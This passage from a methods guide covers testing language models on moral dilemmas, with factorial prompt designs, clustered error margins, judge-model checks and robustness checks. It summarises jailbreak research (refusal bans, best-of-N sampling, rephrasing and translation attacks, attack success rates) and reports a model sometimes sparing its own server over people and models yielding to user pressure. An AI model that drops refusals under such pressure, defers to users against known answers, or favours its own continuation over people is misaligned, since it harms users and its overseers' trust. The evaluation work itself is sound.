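Running a prompt with and without a penalty measures only what the penalty adds to one particular role and ban. To measure each part's effect, alone and alongside the others, a tester needs all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the prompt, with each part either present or absent. Statisticians call this a full factorial design.

### Running the test

1. Choose the dilemmas before seeing any results, and describe each one in full. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o whether to pull the lever. The model answered "Yes" in 14% of replies when the prompt only mentioned the trolley problem by name, and in every reply when the prompt described the case.
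2. Write a sentence for each part and a neutral sentence of the same length to take its place. Otherwise the prompt with all three parts will also be the longest, and its length might affect the answer.
3. Combine the sentences into eight conditions, and put every dilemma to the model in all eight.
4. Swap the order of the options in a random half of the repeats. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), a study in which models chose the worse of two wrongs, used both orders for every pair because models often favour a position.
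5. Repeat each prompt in a new conversation each time, and run the conditions in random order. Himmelreich gave the same version of GPT-4o an identical prompt on 5 and 14 March 2026, and the share of "Yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%.
6. Hide the condition from whoever codes the replies, by showing them the dilemma and the reply but not the prompt. This only partly works, since a reply that begins "As the controller on duty" gives the role away.
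7. Report how many replies received each of the five codes in each condition, and list any dilemmas left out.

These are invented sentences for a railway dilemma:

| Part | Sentence when present | Sentence when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "You are the signal controller on duty today." | "This happened at a busy railway junction today." |
| Ban | "You must not refuse or avoid the question." | "The question comes directly after the story below." |
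| Penalty | "If you don't choose, I'll fail my ethics course." | "I'm taking an ethics course at college this term." |

Both penalty sentences mention an ethics course. If that mention affects the reply, it does so in both versions, so any difference between the replies comes from the threat.

The role sentence should not describe the behaviour that the test measures. For example, "You are a decisive signal controller" partly tells the model to commit to an answer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which crossed personas with classic psychology experiments, reports this flaw in its own design, where the wording of the personas overlapped with several of the outcomes. Using two or three wordings for each part also helps to avoid mistaking the effect of one sentence for the effect of roles or bans in general.

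The plain question has to leave room for the commitment rate to rise. A direct request for a decision, like Huang's, leaves almost none. A more open question, such as "What do you make of this?", would probably produce more hedging. The tester can check this with a small pilot.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to make repeats agree, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. A dilemma on which the model commits 60% of the time at the usual setting may become one on which it always commits. This removes the variation between repeats but exaggerates the differences between dilemmas, tripling their variance in one of Miller's examples.

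### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A tester puts each of 40 harmless dilemmas to a model ten times in each of the eight conditions, which gives 40 × 10 × 8 = 3,200 responses, or 400 per condition.

| Role | Ban | Penalty | Commitments out of 400 | Commitment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 120 | 30% |
| Yes | No | No | 180 | 45% |
| No | Yes | No | 320 | 80% |
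| No | No | Yes | 140 | 35% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 352 | 88% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 188 | 47% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 328 | 82% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 360 | 90% |

The average effect of a part is the mean rate in the four conditions that include it, minus the mean rate in the four that don't:

- Ban: (80 + 88 + 82 + 90)/4 − (30 + 45 + 35 + 47)/4 = 85 − 39.25 = 45.75 points
- Role: (45 + 88 + 47 + 90)/4 − (30 + 80 + 35 + 82)/4 = 67.5 − 56.75 = 10.75 points
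- Penalty: (35 + 47 + 82 + 90)/4 − (30 + 45 + 80 + 88)/4 = 63.5 − 60.75 = 2.75 points

Each of these averages uses all 3,200 responses, so the design needs many fewer responses than three separate experiments would need for the same precision.

The averages don't show how the parts combine. Added alone to the plain question, the role raises the rate by 15 points, the ban by 50 and the penalty by 5. If these effects added up, all three together would raise the rate from 30% to 100%, but the observed rate is 90%. The role, for example, adds only 8 points to a prompt that already has the ban.

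With the ban, the rate is already 80% before the role is added. That leaves at most 20 points to gain, so the role could hardly have added 15 again, and its smaller gain doesn't show that the ban weakens it. Odds, the ratio of commitments to other replies, don't have this ceiling. Without the ban, the role raises the odds from 0.43 to 0.82, or 1.9 times. With the ban, it raises them from 4 to 7.3, or 1.8 times. The role has nearly the same effect in both cases when measured in odds, so anyone who claims that two parts interact should state the scale.

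An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, used a larger design of this kind. They switched four kinds of pressure on and off under two system prompts, which made 32 versions, and applied them to about 30,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. To measure deference, they had the user suggest a wrong answer and counted how often the model adopted it.

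In one kind of pressure, which was close to a penalty, the user promised to trust the model more if it answered as the user preferred and to consider it useless otherwise. According to odds ratios calculated from the published coefficients, this multiplied GPT-5's odds of giving in by about seven, roughly doubled those of Qwen3-Max, and cut those of Gemini 2.5 Pro by more than a third. It had no clear effect on three smaller Qwen models. A penalty could therefore strongly affect some models, in either direction, and still have a small average effect across the group, so testers should report the effects for each model.

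### Why 400 responses are not 400 independent ones

A model's replies to the same dilemma tend to be alike. If it commits nine times in a row, the tenth reply adds little information, and counting that reply as an independent observation makes the result look more precise than it is.

Statisticians measure the resemblance with the within-dilemma correlation, ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) defines the same quantity, for texts by the same person, as the share of the total variation that comes from differences between groups. In the dilemma test, ρ is 0 if the model is equally likely to commit on every dilemma, and 1 if its repeats always agree but some dilemmas get a commitment and others don't. With *m* repeats per dilemma, the variance of the overall rate grows by a factor known as the design effect:

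design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 400 responses in each condition are equivalent to 400/5.5, or about 73, independent ones. For a commitment rate of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/73), or about 0.047. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or roughly 9 points either way. Treating all 400 responses as independent would give a margin of 4 points.

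The correlation may be higher than 0.5. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025), seven openly available models judged the same answers to reasoning questions ten times each. On the main set of questions, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The correlation may be different for moral dilemmas, and a tester can estimate ρ from the test's own data. If ρ were 0.9, the 400 responses would be worth only about 44 independent ones, and the margin would be 12 points.

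More repeats don't solve the problem. With 40 dilemmas and a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited repeats would be worth at most 40/0.5 = 80 independent responses. Using 80 dilemmas with five repeats each would take the same 400 responses per condition, but the design effect would be 3, so the responses would be worth about 133 independent ones and the margin would fall from 9 points to 7. Money for more responses is usually better spent on new dilemmas than on repeats.

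Huang's study ran 1.35 million trials, but each comparison used at most 18 dilemmas, and Huang calculated the margins of error by resampling the dilemmas. Huang writes that the extra calls "buy stable cell estimates, not degrees of freedom". They help measure precisely how these models answer these dilemmas, but provide much less information about how the models would answer others.

Even 40 dilemmas is a small number for the usual corrections. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters, where each cluster is one dilemma with all its replies. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time give one 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against standard margins of error, which rely on the central limit theorem, when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.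 A tester can instead draw 40 dilemmas at random from the original 40, allowing duplicates, recalculate the effects, and repeat this thousands of times. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole clusters in this way. With only a handful of dilemmas, the result is still rough.

### Comparing conditions on the same dilemmas

A dilemma that makes a model hesitate in one condition will probably do so in the others. Because every dilemma appears in all eight conditions, the tester can subtract one condition's rate from another's for each dilemma separately, which removes much of this shared variation. Miller gives the underlying formula for two sets of scores, A and B:

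Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the same dilemmas score high in both conditions, and a larger covariance reduces the uncertainty in the difference between conditions. In the worked example, the rate is 80% with the ban alone and 82% with the ban and a penalty. The margin of error on that 2-point difference would be about 13 points if the two conditions used different dilemmas, but about 6 points if they used the same dilemmas and the rates for each dilemma had a correlation of 0.8 between conditions.

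The average effect of the penalty draws on all eight conditions. For each dilemma, the tester subtracts the commitment rate without a penalty from the rate with one, each based on 40 replies. The 40 differences average 2.75 points. If their standard deviation is 12 points, the standard error is 12/√40 = 1.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 6.5. The tester could not tell whether the penalty had any effect, although the ban's effect of 45.75 points would be clear. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 2.75 points, the test would need about 150 dilemmas. It is better to do this calculation before collecting the data.

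The design effect of 5.5 applies to the rate in a single condition and should not be used to widen the margin of error on a difference between conditions. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name individual people, 2,400 responses were worth only 407 independent ones for comparisons between prompts. Comparisons between models were more precise than they would have been with independent responses, because every model answered the same prompts, so applying the design effect to them would have widened margins that should have been narrowed.

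### Measuring which option the model picks

The worked example so far covers only whether the model commits. Which option it picks needs its own analysis.

For classic trolley problems, the simplest measure is the share of commitments that favour sacrificing the one person. Moral Machine studies vary several features of the people at risk and use the average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the average change in the chance that the model spares a group when one feature of the group changes and the others stay the same. Suppose one group is young and the other elderly, with every other feature balanced across the scenarios. If the model spares the young group 65% of the time and the elderly group 35%, the AMCE for youth is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. A value of 0 means age makes no difference on average, and a negative value means the model spares the elderly more often.

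Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, calculated nine such values for each of 75 model configurations. Standard models judged 10,000 scenarios each, and reasoning models 5,000. Takemoto then measured the distance between each model's nine values and those from the original human experiment, as Kim and colleagues did for roles. Larger models were closer to people, with the distance about 21% shorter for each tenfold increase in size. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models.

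Larger models may come closer to the human results partly because they answer more consistently, a possibility Takemoto also raises, so the result does not necessarily mean that they hold more humanlike values. A small model that chose almost at random would have nine scores near zero, which would put it some distance from the human results. The human data come mostly from Western countries, and the sizes of the commercial models are outside estimates.

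Takemoto publishes each model's share of valid responses alongside its distance. The share matters because an AMCE, like any measure of choice, uses only replies that contain a choice, so it can change, as the baseline can, just because more replies commit. Suppose 30% of replies to the plain question commit and 75% of those favour the sacrifice, while under the ban 80% commit and 60% of those favour it.

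With the plain question, 0.30 × 0.75 = 22.5% of all replies favour the sacrifice, and 70% make no choice. If every reply had made a choice, the share favouring the sacrifice could have been anywhere from 22.5% to 92.5%. Under the ban, the range is 48% to 68%, which lies entirely within the first, so the figures are consistent with the ban having changed no choices. Publishing both ranges alongside the percentages shows this uncertainty. The tester can also compare the two conditions on the dilemmas where the model usually made a choice in both, though the result will apply only to those dilemmas.

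### Attack success rates

The main figure in jailbreak research is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a jailbreak is scored as having worked. It resembles a commitment rate, so a tester may want to compare the two or quote a published success rate for a similar prompt. Such comparisons are often unsound, even between two jailbreak papers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and do so accurately.

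Papers differ in the requests they use. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that answering many of them would not break the rules under any reasonable reading. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model can answer such questions without breaking the rules, but each answer raises the reported success rate.

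The number of attempts can make an even greater difference. Many papers count a request as a success if any of several responses works. Chouldechova and colleagues revisited a comparison in which one method scored 89% and the other 31%. The higher score came from picking the best of 392 responses to each request, while the other method got only one response. If each response has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 98%.

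Repeating a plain request can work without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B unmodified requests 50 times each at a high temperature, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of the same model, the best jailbreak scored 88% and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a test should still give the plain request as many attempts as the jailbreak. Likewise, in a dilemma test, retrying only the three-part prompt would inflate its apparent effect.

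Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small models in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). On one model, a method that rephrased requests beat a method that used a fictional setting by 64% to 32%, but the rephrasing method could generate up to 25 responses per request and the fictional setting got only one. When they limited both to five, the fictional setting won by 66% to 16%. They also reduced the number of starting points for rephrasing in the second comparison, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

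Finally, papers use different judges. Nguyen and colleagues used several methods to score attacks that translated requests into less common languages. The success rate was 96.0% when a program looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a judge model checked whether the response was specific and convincing. Of 50 responses from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal but didn't answer the request. A dilemma test that searched for phrases such as "I can't" would make a similar mistake by counting hedges as commitments.

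A success rate depends on the requests, the number of attempts and the judge, as well as the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a high rate may reveal little about the model. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike, its result can't help tell them apart. A prompt that forbids refusal has the same problem if it gets every model to commit to an answer.

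### Checking a judge model

Reading 3,200 replies by hand takes a long time, so most testers will use a judge model. They can check it by having two people independently code a sample, using the judge's written instructions but not seeing its codes. In the worked example, one reply per dilemma from each condition would make a sample of 320. Conditions with the ban produce few uncommitted replies, so the tester should add more of these to the sample to check them adequately.

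The simplest measure is the share of replies on which the coders agree, but it can mislead. If 90% of replies commit, a judge that answers "commits" every time will agree with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The lazy judge gets a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

It also matters how well the people scoring responses agree with one another. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* checked codes for whether models complied with requests, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checked whether responses broke particular rules. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) and *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) checked what models did with a claim after someone challenged it.

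| Study | Kappa between people | Kappa between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| *You Shouldn't Have Asked* | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, four outcomes | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| *Beyond Social Pressure*, two outcomes | 0.40 | 0.41 to 0.47 |

In the last two studies, the judge did about as well as a second person, so a better judge might not have helped much. The codes themselves were hard to apply. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, even when two people agreed on one of the four outcomes, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. This rose to 85.2% when the outcomes were merged into keeping or dropping the claim. In a dilemma test, the hardest distinction will probably be between a conditional commitment and a hedge. If people disagree there, the tester should rewrite the instructions and also report the results both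 ways, with conditional commitments counted as commitments and as hedges.

Agreement between two judge models is weaker evidence, because both may make the same mistake. Huang's two judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, but Huang still checked difficult cases by hand without seeing the judges' codes.

A judge with good overall accuracy can also create a false difference between conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge scores one system at 46% and the other at 60% because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

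The same thing could happen with a role. Suppose the true commitment rate is 40% with and without the role, and the judge recognises 95% of real commitments. It mistakes 5% of other replies for commitments when there is no role, but 20% when the model is speaking as a confident signal controller. The scored rates are then 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 41% without the role and 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 50% with it. The 9-point difference comes entirely from the judge's errors.

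The tester should therefore calculate the judge's error rates separately for each condition. If they differ, a standard correction is:

true rate = (scored rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

For the role, this gives (0.50 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20) = 0.40, the correct rate. The correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rates, which are uncertain when the human sample is small.

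Running the judge ten times on each reply is a poor substitute for human coding, because its repeated judgments are highly correlated. In most settings Zhang and Martinez studied, adding human labels for 10% of the items cut the average error in the estimated share from 12.2 percentage points to 2.7. They had balanced the labelled sample using the true answers, which makes the improvement larger than it would be with a random sample. The labels also did not improve the classification of individual items.

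### Common failures

Breaking results down by type of reply can reveal mistakes that are hard to see in a summary figure. Himmelreich replicated a study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, which had found a reasoning model from OpenAI to be much more utilitarian than GPT-4o on the trolley problem. He tested four wordings. GPT-4o answered "Yes" to the original one only 14% of the time, but it answered "No" about as rarely. The other 69% of replies were refusals or gave no clear answer. When asked whether pulling the lever is "morally permissible", GPT-4o said "Yes" 99% of the time. Its low score on the original wording came from a failure to commit, which that wording seems to have triggered, rather than from a moral objection.

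*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) points out that balancing the order of the options can hide a model's tendency to always pick the same letter, whatever it stands for. If each option is labelled A half the time, such a model picks each option 50% of the time, the same result as a model with no preference. Separating the replies by option order shows the difference.

| Failure | How it shows in the data |
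|---|---|
| The model follows the letter and ignores the option | The options split about evenly overall, but A wins by the same margin whichever option it stands for |
| The tester reads a lack of commitment as a moral view | Few replies favour the sacrifice, but few oppose it |
| The service changes during the test | Identical prompts give different rates on different days |
| The plain question already gets a choice | The baseline is near 100%, and every part seems to have no effect |
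| One wording produces the effect | The effect shrinks or reverses with a second wording of the same part |
| The model responds to the added sentence | Hedges or unusable replies increase with the penalty, and many discuss the ethics course |
| A few dilemmas produce the effect | The average changes sharply when the tester leaves out one or two dilemmas |
| The judge makes more mistakes in one condition | Human coders overturn its commitments more often there than elsewhere |
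| The analysis treats repeats as independent | The margins widen sharply when the tester resamples whole dilemmas |

Testing many effects raises the risk of a false alarm. The eight conditions allow seven tests for each outcome: three average effects, three interactions between two parts, and one between all three. With two outcomes, that makes 14 tests. If none of the parts had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Himmelreich recommends registering the method in advance, and *evalci* can correct for the number of comparisons. A tester can register the three average effects on commitment as the main results and still explore the rest, as long as the write-up labels those findings exploratory.

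## Deciding what a forced answer shows about the model

Suppose a model hedges on the trolley problem by default but chooses to throw the switch in 95 of 100 replies when the prompt forbids hedging. The tester has learned how the model responds to that prompt. To say anything about the model's values, the tester also needs to know whether it makes the same choice under other prompts.

### Three readings of the same answer

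One interpretation is that a forced answer reveals a preference the model already had but was trained not to state. The blog post *ChatGPT is Secretly a Utilitarian* drew this conclusion from two conversations. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) attributes a more careful version to Mazeika and colleagues, who argued that language models have stable values that a series of forced choices can elicit. This version doesn't require training to have hidden those values.

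On another reading, the prompt creates the answer. This fits Shanahan and colleagues' view that a chatbot works out what suits the character it is playing. It also fits the results of *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), which uses the term "moral scaffolding" for the way labels, instructions and the order of a task help determine the verdict.

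On the most cautious reading, a forced answer shows only how the model behaves under that prompt. Himmelreich reads his own trolley results this way, saying we cannot tell from them whether the model has a lasting disposition or constructs its answers on the spot.

The readings differ in what they predict. If the prompt uncovers a preference, changing the prompt may affect whether the model answers, but the answers it gives should be roughly the same. If the prompt creates the answer, the model may repeat itself under one prompt but choose differently when the tester changes a morally irrelevant detail. The cautious reading makes no prediction about untried prompts. It is always safe, so the tester needs to find out whether the evidence supports a stronger reading.

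### Six checks

The tester should make these changes one at a time, starting with the two that detect simple artefacts.

| Check | Result that supports a claim about the model | Result that undermines it |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | The choice changes no more often than when the tester repeats the original | The choice changes much more often than on repeats |
| Reverse the options | The choice follows the option | The choice follows the letter, the position or the word "yes" |
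| Change the role | The choice is the same in several roles with no obvious moral outlook | A signal controller and a station manager choose differently |
| Remove the ban | The model still usually picks the same option | The model usually picks the other option, or says the two are equal |
| Ask for free text | The model recommends the same option in its own words | The model recommends the other option or a third course |
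| Repeat on another day | The rates are about the same | The rates differ although the prompt and model version do not |

If a model goes back to hedging when the tester lifts the ban on hedging, the result is inconclusive. The model may have a preference that it doesn't state unless forced, or it may have no preference. The tester can then report only what the model chooses when forced.

### Rewording the question

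Small changes in wording can reverse an answer, as Röttger and colleagues found with political statements. To measure how often rewording has this effect, the tester first needs to know how often the model reverses its answer when given the same prompt again.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured both, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict. Another model then edited the posts without changing the conflict. Two people checked 100 of the edited posts and judged that all preserved it.

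| Change | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (three repeats did not all agree) | 8.3% |
| Trivial edit, such as a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Added cue about who was to blame | 10.8% |
| Retelling in the third person, or without the forum's jargon | 24.3% |

On average, trivial edits made no more difference than asking again, but models differed. Trivial edits changed 7.3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, while its repeats disagreed on only 3.9% of posts. Retelling the story had a much larger effect on every model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a new point of view can subtly change how responsible somebody seems, so some of these reversals may not be mistakes.

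The added cues sometimes backfired. Having the narrator say "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made the models slightly more likely to blame the narrator.

After a post was edited, verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54% of the time, compared with 9% of verdicts that blamed the other party. Verdicts were also more likely to change on posts where a model's repeated answers varied. A forced answer is therefore least reliable on close dilemmas, which are the ones testers usually choose.

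Text that has nothing to do with the dilemma can also change the answer. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short texts and 30 pictures, divided equally between pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. One text might describe a picnic and another a foul smell. They placed these before questions from existing moral tests and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. They gave the texts to GPT-4.1 and three small models, and the pictures to small models only.

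In dilemmas with no clear answer, the texts moved the probability of choosing an option by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. In easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the right action by about 30 points. But unpleasant texts were never more than about 9 points worse than neutral ones in these cases, so most of Llama's drop came from the extra text and not from the text's mood. Mood mattered more when Gemma 3 4B judged other people's everyday actions. Unpleasant texts made it 48 points more likely to call an action wrong, and 53 points more likely than neutral texts did.

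People are not perfectly stable either. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so, though critics dispute the validity of such experiments. According to *Do large language models rank moral values?*, it is unsettled whether wording and order affect models more than people. A model whose answers change when a question is reworded may therefore still have values in whatever sense an easily distracted person does, but a single answer is poor evidence of what those values are.

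### When the answer ought to change

A model can pass the rewording check because it misses differences in wording. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested for this by slightly rewording 30 short scenarios in ways that greatly changed their meaning. A total of 374 Americans rated either the original or the changed versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

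| Original and changed version | People's average ratings | GPT-4o mini's average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |

People's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points, compared with 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.42 for GPT-4o mini. These models are now old, and newer ones may read more closely. The method is still useful because it shows whether a steady answer comes from a steady preference or from recognising a familiar story. For example, a tester could put the five people in a trolley problem on a track that the trolley will not reach, and if the model still throws the switch, that would show it is not weighing lives.

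Ajayi and colleagues used a subtler version of this check. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. They took 100 statements from Mazeika and colleagues' forced-choice test and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They compared all seven versions with each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed a comparison if it always chose better versions at least as often as worse ones.

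GPT-5.4 passed 41% of these comparisons without reasoning and 59% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54% and 74%. The test is strict because one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure, but the results still suggest that Mazeika and colleagues' forced choices made the models' values look more coherent than they are.

### Reversing the options

GPT-4o mini answered "Yes" every time Himmelreich asked whether to pull the lever. When he asked instead whether he should *not* pull it, so that "Yes" meant leaving it alone, the model still answered "Yes" 91% of the time. By contrast, o3-mini switched from "Yes" in every reply to "No" in every reply, as a model that consistently favours pulling the lever should.

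The same problem can make a model appear to have a whole set of values. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated Takemoto's earlier Moral Machine study and got nearly the same results for Llama 2 7B. They noticed that the program generating the scenarios had not balanced the options. "Case 1" favoured the larger group three times as often as "Case 2" did, and pedestrians always appeared under one label and passengers under the other. A model that simply preferred one label would appear to care about group size and pedestrians.

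Oh and Demberg corrected the program and tested eight models. Two small OLMo models chose "Case 2" in 99% and 96% of replies, and many of their preferences were close to zero. Three larger models, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had preferences on several features, though many of these differed substantially from those in the original study.

The researchers then gave four of the openly available models the balanced scenarios in 16 formats, varying details such as the labels, order and punctuation. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of scenarios, and none of the others exceeded 1.3%. This measure is strict, because a single different answer rules a scenario out. On average, a change of format altered 21% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers. If 15 such changes acted independently, only about 3% of scenarios would keep the same answer throughout, so the instability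 must be concentrated in some scenarios. The model was most consistent about saving more lives and saving people over pets.

One of the formats told the model never to begin its reply with "I", a mild ban on refusal that Oh and Demberg call "jailbreaking". The ban changed 87% of Llama 2 7B's valid answers, and 97% when the labels also changed to A and B. The model had mostly chosen "Case 1" in the original format, but it always chose B with the ban and the letters, so the prompt created the answer. In Llama 3.1 70B, the ban changed 12% of answers, about as many as a change of punctuation did, so the effect of the same instruction can vary greatly between models.

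Averaging over both orders removes this kind of bias from the score but doesn't reveal a preference. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) averages the moral scores a model gets on a rating scale and on its reverse, because there is no way to tell which score is closer to the model's actual profile. It does not claim that the average is closer than either score.

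### A model's own server on the side track

Some models can only give forced answers. In *Jev Meets the Trolley Problem*, Landes (2026) tested Jev, a "decision model" that outputs a choice and a probability instead of text. Landes compared it with 13 other models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, used through a service that returns decisions.

Jev would divert the trolley from five people to one stranger. Landes then replaced the stranger with Jev's own server. Jev's scores for sacrificing the server were 0.69, 0.67 and 0.72 in three runs with one wording, and 0.40, 0.41 and 0.36 with a shorter wording that mentioned the harm to the server first. A tester who used only the first prompt would have reported that Jev sacrifices itself, while one who used only the second would have reported that it lets five people die to save itself. Repeating either prompt would have made the tester more confident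 in that conclusion. Because the wording and the order changed together, we can't tell from this example which of them mattered.

Landes also raised the number of people to 20 and tried 24 wordings in both orders, making 48 versions. Jev kept its server in 16 of them. Other models kept theirs in anywhere from 0 versions (GPT-6 Luna) to 47 (Von), and eight of the 13 did so more often than Jev.

Jev's results don't seem to show a settled drive for self-preservation. When Landes put the server on a footbridge, Jev pushed it off to save five people in 40 of 48 versions, giving it up more readily than it did at the switch to save 20. GPT-6 Luna's perfect record is better evidence of a stable choice, at least for this dilemma. Landes counted a version as keeping the server if its average score was 0.5 or lower, so a tiny change in a score near 0.5 could change how that version was counted. This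 is one author's test, and Landes presents the counts as descriptive, not as 48 independent trials.

### Changing the role, removing the ban and asking for free text

Changing the model's role is informative only if the new role doesn't dictate the answer, as the role of a strict utilitarian does. GPT-4o's reversal on social status is a problem for the first reading, because the role of "a progressive person" doesn't specify whom to save in a crash. Even the model's position in the story can change its answers. *GYROval* gave 20 models scenarios in which they advised someone, acted as an agent, chose on a person's behalf or judged someone else's behaviour. On one of its two scales of cultural values, the most sensitive model's answers varied 6.5 times as much between these positions as the least sensitive model's.

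Allowing neutral answers shows how much of a model's decisiveness came from the prompt. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) had 24 models compare values such as truthfulness and privacy in the abstract, then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas involving those values. The models had to pick a side in one condition, and could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the other.

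In the abstract comparisons, every model gave one of these neutral answers at least 48% of the time, and some almost always did. The models varied more in the dilemmas, where Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still picked a side most of the time and some Mistral models almost never did. A forced-choice test would have recorded a preference in every case.

But the forced answers did carry some information. Mahajan and colleagues ranked the values for each model twice, first by the abstract preferences it stated when neutral answers were available, and then by its forced choices in the dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.7, compared with 0.2 when the abstract preferences were forced too. This supports a modest version of the first reading, in which models have some real priorities and forced answers mix them with arbitrary ones. When the models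 could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few decisive answers remained to produce a reliable ranking.

Offering an option such as "depends" may also encourage models to stay neutral, so a high rate of "depends" answers does not prove indifference. The models that Dickerson and colleagues tested rarely chose to flip a coin to decide who got the kidney, but "depends" is closer to ordinary hedging, so models may choose it more readily.

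The free-text check goes further by removing the list of answers. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva sent the models only the Reddit post, with no instructions or labels, 55% of verdicts differed from those under the standard prompt. The models gave no verdict 21% of the time, and the share blaming the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. The models mostly offered support and practical advice. Keeping the labels but asking for the explanation first changed 23% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt changed a similar share.

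The free-text figures have two weaknesses. The bare post left out both the instruction to judge and the fixed answers, so the drop in blame may come from either change. A judge model also had to convert the advice into verdicts, and two people doing the same task agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.57). They agreed more on whether the narrator was at fault at all (0.76), so the drop in blame is more credible than the exact share of changed verdicts.

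When four reasoning models judged the same sample of posts, 19% of their verdicts still changed with the format. The reasoning models Himmelreich tested were much steadier on the switch case, which is far more familiar than the quarrels in the posts. A model that is stable on the trolley problem may therefore not be stable on new dilemmas.

### Repeating the test on another day

GPT-4o's rate of "Yes" answers fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, so one session is not enough to rely on. Even a very large test on one day would not have revealed this change, because the rate was between 30.0% and 30.4% in every quarter of the first session's 1,000 replies. Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed the safety filters or other software around the model. He recommends recording the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI returns with each reply to identify the configuration that produced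 it, and regrets not having done so.

Most of the fall in "Yes" replies came from GPT-4o choosing either answer less often. It answered "Yes" or "No" in 51% of replies in the first session and 31% in the second. If the balance between the two answers had stayed the same, "Yes" would still have fallen to about 18% of replies. The rest of the fall could be chance, since the second session produced only 31 "Yes" or "No" answers. A change between days may therefore reflect a model's willingness to answer more than which answer it chooses.

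### Does forced choice exaggerate values or hide them?

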